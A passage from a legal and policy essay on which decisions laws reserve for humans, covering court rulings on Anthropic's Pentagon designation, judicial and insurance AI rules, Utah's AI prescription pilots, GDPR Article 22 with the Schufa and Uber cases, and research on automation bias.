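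The courts have ruled differently on two versions of the designation. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security tasks. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

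Neither court had to decide whether a machine may kill. A company's contract terms are a limited safeguard, since the military can turn to another supplier. Anthropic says it restricts weapons use because current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions safely, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*. That reason would no longer apply to a reliable model, but Heyns and Asaro would still object to it.

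## Which decisions has the law reserved for humans?

Some civilian laws reserve a decision for humans however well machines perform, whereas Anthropic's limit on lethal weapons depends on how reliable the technology is. Such laws are less common than those that allow an automated decision and add a right to human review, as Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Most of the laws that reserve a decision for humans concern courts or medicine, and many reserve only the power to refuse.

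### Judges

France adopted its rule on automated processing in court decisions in 1978, after a newspaper exposed a government plan to link citizens' files through a single identification number. Under the version that parliament passed in 2018, no court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of their personality (quoted in Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues, 2018, *L'IA du Quotidien peut elle être Éthique?*).

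The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° CL104* (2018), which sets out both rules, has a weaker rule for other decisions with legal effects, prohibiting them only if they are based *solely* on such processing. An official could therefore combine a personality profile with her own assessment, but a judge could not base a sentence even partly on a score for impulsiveness. The judge may still use AI to search case law or summarize documents. The article sets no penalty, so a defendant's main remedy would be an appeal. Besse and colleagues wrote in 2018 that companies and agencies often ignored the weaker rule and that no authority had yet punished a breach.

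The French rule was aimed at personality profiles. A language model that read a case file and drafted a verdict on the evidence might not evaluate anyone's personality, so the rule arguably would not apply to it. Italy's AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025*, in force since October 2025, is broader. Article 15 reserves for magistrates every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. AI may help organize the courts and do clerical work. The article sets no penalty either, and the law creates no duties for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, so the reservation restricts magistrates more than the companies that sell them software. Article 13 lets professionals such as lawyers use AI only for support tasks, according to the Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio's *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*.

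An Italian magistrate could still ask a chatbot for a ruling, agree with it and sign it, and it would be hard to say who had decided. Colombia's Constitutional Court faced a similar problem in 2024. A judge in Cartagena had ruled that an autistic boy's family should not have to pay fees for his therapy, and had included ChatGPT's answers to his legal questions in the judgment. The Court found that the family's insurer had still received a fair hearing, because the judge had reached and justified his decision before he consulted the chatbot. A judge who asked ChatGPT first and then looked for reasons to agree would have a much weaker defence. The Court also held that AI may not replace a judge in weighing evidence, reasoning or deciding, and that judges must disclose their use of it and check its answers. It ordered the council that administers the courts to issue guidelines.

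The EU's AI Act also addresses judicial decisions in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. Under the recital, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". The Act's binding articles do not reserve judgments for humans. They classify AI that helps judges research or apply the law as high-risk, and the resulting duties will not start until December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

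American courts have been more willing to let judges use scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the program ProPublica examined in Florida, rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not examine the company's secret formula, and that the score described groups of offenders rather than him.

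Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give other reasons for the sentence, and reports containing a score must include a warning for judges about its limitations. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Under *Loomis*, AI may advise a judge but not decide. This is hard to enforce, because even an honest judge may not know how much a score influenced her. Loomis's judge said he would have given the same sentence without the score, but nobody could check that. The French rule is clearer because the score should play no part in the decision. But it would probably exclude a good tool that showed judges which defendants they could safely release. The New York bail study suggests such a tool could keep many people out of jail.

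### Predicting crimes

The AI Act bans some crime prediction before a case reaches court. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may sell or use an AI system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether to fine its own public authorities.

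The Act's reason is the presumption of innocence. People should be judged on what they have done, not on AI predictions based on things like their nationality, debts, number of children or type of car. Police therefore may not use software that lists a man as a future burglar because he is young, owes money and lives in a certain district. They may use AI to help an officer assess someone whom verifiable facts, such as fingerprints on a broken window, already link to a crime.

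In line with the argument for individual judgement, the ban limits the grounds for a decision, but it applies only to machines. A detective who suspected the same young man for the same reasons would not break the AI Act, although he might break laws against discrimination. The word "solely" may also create a loophole. If the man had once been seen near a burgled house, the police might argue that their software relied on a fact as well as a profile, and the courts would have to decide whether that was enough to avoid the ban.

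### Insurance refusals

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before they provide a treatment. An insurer can refuse if it considers the treatment medically unnecessary. An older California rule barred any individual except a qualified clinician from refusing on these grounds, but it didn't cover computer programs because they aren't individuals. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) extended the restriction to software, which since January 2025 may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician has to make that judgement after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

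Insurers may still use AI in their reviews if it takes account of the patient's own records, does not rely solely on data about groups, and is open to inspection. The regulator can fine a health plan that breaks the rules, and a wilful violation is a crime. A written refusal to a doctor must also name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number. The doctor can then call a particular person and ask for reasons, which provides some of the answerability that Tasioulas thinks a machine cannot offer.

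Many other states have followed. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven that passed such laws in 2026 alone. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan's *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) finds that the year's laws share one principle, that an insurer may not rely on AI as the sole basis for denying care. But the laws' wording differs in important ways.

| State | Rule on refusals | In force |
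|---|---|---|
| California | Software may not refuse, delay or change care | Since January 2025 |
| Texas | Software may not make a refusal, even partly | Since September 2025 |
| Washington | Only a licensed clinician may refuse, and AI may not be the sole means of refusing, delaying or changing care | Since June 2026 |
| Iowa | AI may not be the sole basis for refusing, delaying or downgrading a request | Since July 2026 |
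| Georgia | A licensed provider must review and approve each refusal | From January 2027 |
| Utah | A clinician must use independent judgement that AI does not dictate | From January 2027 |

Georgia's law comes close to letting AI decide subject to approval, since software can prepare a refusal for a clinician to sign. Texas appears much stricter. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", and lets the insurance commissioner audit their use of such systems at any time. But the final version dropped words from an earlier draft that would also have prevented software from suggesting or recommending a refusal. If a program recommends refusing a scan and a doctor agrees after a quick look, an insurer could argue that the doctor made the whole decision, and a patient could reply that the program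 partly made it. The law still lets insurers use AI for administrative support and to detect fraud, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025).

Arizona addresses this problem by requiring a physician to review each case individually and use "independent medical judgment", according to *A new law in this state bans automated insurance claim denials* (Arcand, 2025). However, no state can guarantee this protection under every kind of insurance, because state insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that fund their own health plans.

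### Why reserve only refusals?

The insurance laws are stricter about refusals than approvals. In Washington, an insurer may let AI approve a request under certain conditions, but a licensed clinician must review the case before the insurer refuses it (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). California also lets an insurer's ordinary staff approve requests. In Italy, by contrast, a magistrate may not leave either a conviction or an acquittal to AI, perhaps because a criminal verdict also affects victims and the public.

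Rules that reserve only refusals for humans suit prior authorization well. The patient's own doctor has already decided that the treatment is necessary, so a person has considered the case even when software approves the request. A wrong refusal also usually does more harm than a wrong approval, as with welfare payments.

Under California's law, a clinician must make any decision to modify a doctor's request for treatment. Software therefore may not cut a request for twenty sessions of physiotherapy to eight, and insurers cannot pass off such a partial refusal as an approval.

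### AI therapy

Illinois has reserved therapy for humans. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the professional reviews and approves it. It may also schedule appointments, handle bills and keep notes, but a client must consent in writing before the professional uses AI on a recorded session. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

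The Act defines therapeutic communication broadly enough to include offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress. An Illinois clinic could not offer treatment by Therabot, even with the same supervision and good results as in the trial. The Act exempts religious counselling, support from people who have had similar problems, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. A lonely person in Illinois can therefore still use a companion app.

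Nevada passed a similar law in 2025, and five more states restricted AI therapy in 2026, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). The laws differ in strength. Vermont forbids AI to deliver mental health services independently, while Tennessee only forbids companies to present an AI system as a qualified professional. A company could presumably still sell a therapy chatbot in Tennessee if it didn't call the chatbot a therapist. Silverboard and colleagues report that Delaware has gone beyond mental health by barring any nonhuman entity from being licensed as a doctor, nurse or physician assistant.

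### Utah's experiment with prescriptions

Utah is moving in the opposite direction. A state office can suspend a rule for one company for a year, with up to two extensions, to see whether the rule is still necessary. In January 2026 the state announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions that doctors had already written for chronic conditions. At first a doctor had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. If the system proved safe, doctors would instead check each renewal soon after it was sent, and eventually check only a random sample.

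The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the agreement only after the system was in use, asked the state in April 2026 to suspend it immediately. The Board called overseeing refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners". It argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and other drugs, and that without one, patients may stay on an outdated treatment for years. Approving a refill can therefore do harm too. Prior authorization differs in this respect, because a doctor has just recommended the treatment.

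The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the AI itself had to ask about side effects and drug interactions. It could not change a treatment or prescribe controlled substances. This answered the Board's concern about the first phase, but not about later phases, in which most patients would get their pills before a doctor reviewed their case. The state later removed two drugs from the list and raised the requirement for leaving the first phase from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines.

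On 5 October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions, for acne. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the software chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how oversight will loosen:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
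- For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks at least 10 percent of prescriptions once a month.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot can move to its second stage only after it has reached a certain number of patients, doctors have agreed with the AI at least 95 percent of the time, and the AI has missed no case that its safety rules should have stopped. The pilot excludes children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. Patients keep a right to opt out, because they can talk to a human doctor at any time, free of charge.

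Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, even if no physician has seen it. The state presents this as a way to keep someone accountable. Having a named physician may help a patient who wants compensation, and companies must also have insurance or set money aside for claims. But a physician who has not seen the case cannot explain why the AI chose a particular cream, and risks becoming the kind of "moral crumple zone" that Yeung warned about. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello said of Doctronic's renewals that the courts had not yet decided whether the company behind the AI would be responsible in the way a doctor is.

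Utah's policy is more consistent than it looks. From January 2027, the state will require clinicians to make insurance refusals while letting AI grant some prescriptions. The office also follows a version of the irreversibility rule, since it is less willing to test AI where a mistake would do more harm or be harder to undo. But it adds that "nothing is excluded forever", so it is deciding how much evidence each task requires rather than permanently reserving any task for humans.

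H.R. 238, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would remove one federal obstacle to wider use of AI to prescribe drugs. It would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it. MobiHealthNews' *Proposed legislation paves the way for AI to prescribe drugs* reported these terms when the bill went to committee.

### The reasons lawmakers gave

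Few of these laws explicitly cite dignity as their basis. The French law of 1978 comes close, since its first article requires that computing not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. In Illinois, a campaign group, the Consumer Federation of America, praised the therapy law as a reminder that innovation must not come at the expense of "safety, ethics, or human dignity", but the legislature's stated purpose was to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI.

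When the French government proposed in 2018 to let public authorities make more fully automated decisions, senators warned in an amendment (Sénat, *Aperçu de l'amendement*) that an algorithm may fail to account for relevant circumstances in unusual cases because nobody programmed it to consider them. They concluded that authorities should automate only decisions that require no discretion. Their warning fits software that follows fixed rules better than it fits current language models, which can respond to facts their designers never thought of, though not always correctly.

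Washington put more emphasis on accountability. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) states that patients cannot always tell who decided on their coverage or how, and that licensed professionals should remain responsible. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, cited a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices as reasons for the state's pilots. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, plus the medicine, whereas a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. A rule that reserves prescribing for doctors may leave people who cannot afford the visit without treatment.

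Some of the laws also protect professions. The Washington State Medical Association helped develop the state's insurance law with a hospital association and a group of surgeons. A representative of Illinois's social workers called the therapy law a win for "both public protection and professional integrity", in a statement that Southern Illinois Now published. Indiana and Illinois have restricted the use of AI in "downcoding", in which an insurer pays a doctor for a cheaper service than the one billed, so the doctor is the first to lose money. A profession's interest in a rule is a reason to ask for evidence that patients benefit, but it doesn't make the rule wrong, since doctors may know better than legislators what software misses.

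Some of these reasons would no longer hold if AI improved. If the Illinois law is meant to keep out unqualified providers, a chatbot that proved as safe and effective as a therapist would weaken the case for it, yet the law has no procedure for approving one. Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, said only physicians should be able to deny care, because they have taken an oath to do no harm. More accurate AI would not affect that reason. But the physicians who deny care on behalf of insurers have taken that oath too, and patients were complaining about their denials long before insurers used AI.

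## What right to human review does the law give?

Laws that reserve tasks for humans don't cover most consequential decisions. When software refuses someone a loan or blocks their work account, that person usually has to rely on a more general right. The most influential version is Article 22 of the GDPR. Other countries have similar rights, but their laws differ on whether a company needs a special reason to let a machine decide or only has to offer human review afterwards.

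### Why Europe adopted the rule

The 1995 Data Protection Directive extended an idea from France's 1978 law to decisions of all kinds. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

The European Commission gave two reasons while drafting the directive. In 1990 it argued that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, which they cannot do if a powerful institution judges them only by their "data shadow", the picture of them in its files. In 1992 it added that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility. This was an early description of automation bias. However, when an official defers to the machine in this way, a rule about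 *solely* automated decisions protects people only if courts interpret "solely" broadly.

In *The Right to Human Intervention* (2019), Kanellopoulou-Botti, Panagopoulou and colleagues link the rule to dignity. They think it responds to a fear that institutions will treat people as instruments ("instrumentalization"), which Kant's rule and the German object formula also forbid. When the GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018, its Article 22 kept the rule and added minimum safeguards.

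### Was there a decision?

Suppose a self-employed plasterer in Cologne applies online for a 6,000-euro loan to replace his van. The bank gets his score from a credit bureau, finds it below the minimum and refuses him within a minute. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), Article 22 applies only if there was a decision, it was solely automated, and it had a legal or similarly significant effect.

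A lender turned down an applicant who had a poor score from Schufa, Germany's leading credit bureau. The lender's refusal was clearly a decision, but Schufa argued that it had merely supplied a number. The applicant had asked how Schufa calculated the score, and Schufa described its method only in outline, claiming that the details were a trade secret.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could be left without an explanation, because the lender, which makes the decision, usually does not know how the bureau calculated the score, and the bureau would have no duty to explain it. The plasterer can therefore make demands of both companies. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case, so the ruling is less helpful if the bank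 treats the score as one piece of information among several.

The ruling also largely settled a dispute, described by Kanellopoulou-Botti and colleagues, over whether Article 22 bans automated decisions or merely lets people object to them. The Court treated it as a ban with exceptions, so it applies even if nobody complains. This matters because many people don't know they can ask for a human to intervene. In a survey by the Dutch data-protection authority, nearly two in five residents were unaware of this right, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

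### Was it solely automated and significant?

Guidelines from European data-protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". If a bank employee merely clicked "confirm" before the refusal went out, the bank could not claim under these guidelines that a human had decided. The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance adds that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case calls for it.

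Judges in Amsterdam applied a similar test in 2023, in a case Turki describes in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026). Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. A lower court had accepted that Uber's staff were sufficiently involved, but the appeal court disagreed about three of the drivers. Uber had not heard their side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result.

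The court expected Uber to prove that its reviewers were more than a formality. If the plasterer had to prove that human review at his bank was only a formality, he would probably fail, because he cannot see what the bank's employees do.

The effect of the decision is easier to establish. The GDPR's recitals give two examples of a significant effect: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and rejection by recruitment software without human involvement. Cancelling someone's contract or refusing them a social benefit has a legal effect. Choosing which advertisement to show the plasterer would normally have neither kind of effect.

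### Does an exception apply?

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions on three grounds:

- The decision is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorizes it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The plasterer's bank would most likely rely on the contract exception. That exception requires automation to be necessary, not just cheaper, and the bank's case is weaker if a human could have decided equally effectively. An online lender that receives 50,000 applications a week can argue necessity more convincingly than a local bank that receives 50. Consent is a weaker basis if the plasterer had to tick a box to be considered for a loan at all. The rules are stricter if the software uses sensitive data, such as his health or ethnicity.

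If no exception applies, the automated refusal is unlawful, and the bank cannot fix this just by offering a review afterwards. The plasterer can complain to the data-protection authority or go to court, and can claim compensation for any harm, but he still has no right to the loan.

### What can the applicant demand?

If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the plasterer can give his point of view, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene. The bank normally has a month to respond. He might explain that he earns little every winter and send three years of invoices to show that his income recovers every spring. Article 22 sets no standard for the reviewer, so the bank may consider the invoices properly and still refuse him.

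He can contest the decision much more effectively if he knows the reasons for it. Only a non-binding recital to Article 22 mentions an explanation, and scholars disagreed for years about whether people had a right to one. The Court of Justice ruled on the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, relying on the GDPR's separate right of access to personal data. In that case, an Austrian phone company had refused someone a ten-euro-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged them a poor risk.

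The Court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so sending the customer a complex formula is not enough. One suitable method could be to tell them how different data would have changed the result. For example, the plasterer might learn that he would have passed if he had paid one phone bill on time. Participants in a study by Binns and colleagues responded relatively well to such explanations.

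A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to the authority or court, which decides what the customer may see. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide the information.

Such an explanation lets people find mistakes, but it does not provide answerability in Tasioulas's sense. The plasterer may learn exactly how an unpaid bill lowered his score without anyone telling him why one unpaid bill should count for so much.

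### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for making solely automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about it (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the authority made the decision on 17 August and published it four days later. The fine is the second-largest so far under the GDPR.

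The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers the years 2018 to 2022. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, permanently if the ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French data-protection authority, explains that the decisions were automated because no human took part in them, and significant because a blocked driver could not work or earn through the app.

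Uber disputes this. It says it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021, as Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία* reports. It also says its policies include human reviews and a chance to contest decisions. The low number of drivers is a good argument for a smaller fine, but it doesn't help a driver who loses his income. If the review comes only after deactivation, he also goes without that income while he waits. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being".

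Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that fines annulled in court or still being challenged by companies made up close to 40 percent of the total value of GDPR fines.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets a stricter rule for this kind of work, requiring a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Offering review after an automatic suspension would therefore not satisfy the directive. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

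### The AI Act's oversight duties

Article 22 does not apply if a loan officer considers the plasterer's score and then refuses him herself. The EU's AI Act covers some of these mixed decisions. It classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many systems for hiring, managing workers and granting public benefits. Three of its articles concern human involvement:

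- Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also tell people when a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.
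- Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The plasterer could use Article 86 against the loan officer's decision, since the article also covers decisions that are only partly automated. But none of these articles entitles him to have anyone reconsider his application. The bank must have someone who can override the software, but that person may never look at his application.

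He will also have to wait until 2 December 2027, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties by 16 months, as Orrick explains. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using an old scoring program for years without meeting the new requirements. It is less clear how the amendment affects Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but applies only to high-risk systems.

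### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 itself, replacing the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organizations may make them. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could claim that automation was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

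This would weaken one of the plasterer's best arguments, that his bank could easily have asked an employee to decide. Turki reports that the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to past cases and concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position against the drivers whose accounts it deactivated. The Commission also wanted to let companies reject some requests for personal data made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. In a related case in 2023, Uber drivers used such requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work.

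The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, has been more cautious. The German news site Netzpolitik reported in *Datenschutz-Reform* that the Council's first draft, in February 2026, would have kept the existing ban. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), then restored part of the Commission's idea. Its recital on Article 22 still describes a right, but adds that a company may automate a decision even if a human could make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one.

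The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary of the position, does not mention any change to Article 22. If the agreed text keeps the wording from May, the plasterer could still demand a review but would find it harder to argue that a human should have made the original decision. The October position on requests for personal data is narrower than the Commission's proposal. It lets organizations refuse requests if they can show abusive intent, such as when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm.

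None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree on its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and EU leaders hope to finish by the end of 2027. Until then, the current Article 22 applies.

### The United Kingdom, China and California

The UK has already made a larger change than the Commission proposes. In February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Article 22B keeps strict limits on decisions that use sensitive data, but a company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to fully automate other significant decisions. Article 22C instead requires the company to tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows the government to specify what counts as meaningful human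 involvement.

If the plasterer lived in Leeds, he could still ask for a person to review the refusal, but he usually could not object to software having made it. This may make little difference to him, because a bank in Germany can often use the contract exception to let software decide. It may matter more to drivers, since software could block them and they would earn nothing while they sought a review.

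China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 seems stronger as written. Under Article 24, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can reject a decision that a machine made alone. The article has no exceptions for contracts or consent, but it does not specify who must make the new decision, or how soon. The Cyberspace Administration, which leads enforcement, is a government body, not an independent regulator.

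California's rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" will apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses must tell people before using it and explain its logic on request. They must also let people opt out, but can often avoid this by offering an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and are able to change the result.

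This definition of human involvement is clearer than the one in the text of Article 22. However, the rules might not help a Californian with the plasterer's problem, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law already covers. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but does not require a person to review the refusal.

| Law | May a machine decide alone? | What can the person demand? |
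|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Only for a contract, under a law or with explicit consent | Usually human intervention and a chance to respond and contest |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Generally yes, with strict limits on sensitive data | Human intervention and a chance to respond and contest |
| China: Article 24 | Yes, unless the person rejects a significant decision | An explanation, and not to be bound by the decision |
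| California, from 2027 | Yes, with advance notice | Often an opt-out or a human appeal, at the business's choice |

### Is this becoming a human right?

In *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), the international lawyer Yuval Shany argued that the right to a human decision found in these national rules was well on its way to becoming a universal human right. It would be a new right, because existing rights to privacy, free expression and due process do not readily include it.

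Shany distinguishes a human right from an ordinary legal right by three features: everyone has it, nobody can lose it, and states must protect it, including against companies. New human rights also tend to need a moral justification, evidence of a problem serious enough to justify the burden of a remedy, and broad political support. He finds that lawmakers have already offered the usual kind of moral justification. They worry that automated decisions may be arbitrary or discriminatory, that nobody is accountable for them, and that people cannot take part in them. Some also argue that letting a machine without empathy judge the data about a person, instead of the person, is incompatible with human dignity.

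The right has spread beyond the EU. An African Union convention that includes it came into force in June 2023. Kenya's data regulator adopted a similar approach in 2026, requiring organizations to let people contest decisions before a human who can reverse them. Non-binding charters in Italy, Portugal and Spain also refer to the right.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization separate from the EU, included a version of this right in Convention 108+, the 2018 update to its data-protection treaty. Under the convention, each person has a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". By late 2023, 31 states had ratified it, out of the 38 needed to bring it into force. The wording more clearly protects the chance to be heard than the right to a human decision. If a future AI could understand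 the plasterer's account of his winter income and change its answer, a bank might argue that his views had been taken into consideration.

The Council of Europe's separate convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires states to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. States must also provide effective remedies and give people enough information to contest decisions that AI made or substantially influenced, but the convention does not give everyone a right to have a human decide.

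Shany acknowledges that these laws differ on whether the right is a ban, an opt-out or an appeal. This weakens his argument more than he allows, because a country can support one form while rejecting another. The British reform and the Commission's proposal, both later than his article, make it easier for companies to automate decisions but still let people ask for human intervention. Political support therefore seems to be shifting from a right not to have a machine decide to a right to contest its decision.

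The exception for consent also fits awkwardly with the idea of a right that nobody can lose. People can waive some protections without giving up the underlying right, as when a defendant pleads guilty instead of going to trial. But a court checks that the defendant understands the plea, whereas a loan applicant may agree to an automated decision by ticking a box he has not read.

Shany suggests that the UN Human Rights Council or General Assembly could speed up the process by recognizing the right and specifying what it requires. A resolution that didn't specify this would be easier to pass, but governments could then claim to respect the right whether they banned automated refusals or only let people appeal them.

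## Does human review protect people in practice?

A right to human review helps only if reviewers notice and correct mistakes. If the employee who reviews the German plasterer's loan application agrees with every score she sees, her review does not protect him. If she overrules scores on a hunch, she may turn away people who should have received a loan. Experiments have found both problems. Reviewers have done better in some real agencies, particularly when they had information that the software lacked.

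### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation even though the file contradicts it, or may not look for a problem because the program didn't flag one. Even a diligent reviewer can make these mistakes, because after watching a program get 99 cases right, she has good reason to trust it and no warning that the hundredth is different.

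Simple software can have the same effect. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a program that applies legal rules to help caseworkers make decisions. Citizens can read in a public register of algorithms that the caseworker has the final say, which the paper calls a "comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers may trust Avola because it seems only to apply the law. The paper identifies this as a risk but does not measure how often it happens.

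The opposite mistake is to override good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A judge might jail a woman because she seemed rude in court, even though an accurate program rated her as safe to release.

The number of overrides does not show whether reviewers more often accept wrong recommendations or reject right ones. In Poland, a program classified unemployed people to determine what help they received, and job-centre clerks could change the classification. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-rights group, clerks did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. This rate suggests rubber-stamping, but it would also result if the program made mistakes equally rarely and the clerks corrected them all. To judge reviewers, researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong.

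### Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials were free to disagree with an algorithm, and others required human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. He also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and software companies to avoid responsibility.

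Some of his evidence came from an experiment he published with Yiling Chen in 2019, in which people predicted how defendants would behave. As *Man and machine* (2026) summarizes it, participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. The recommendations also affected predictions about high-risk Black and white defendants differently.

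Green would require agencies, before they use an algorithm, to show that it is suitable for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed kind of oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas most laws assume that a competent reviewer will catch mistakes.

### Experiments on hiring, lending and medicine

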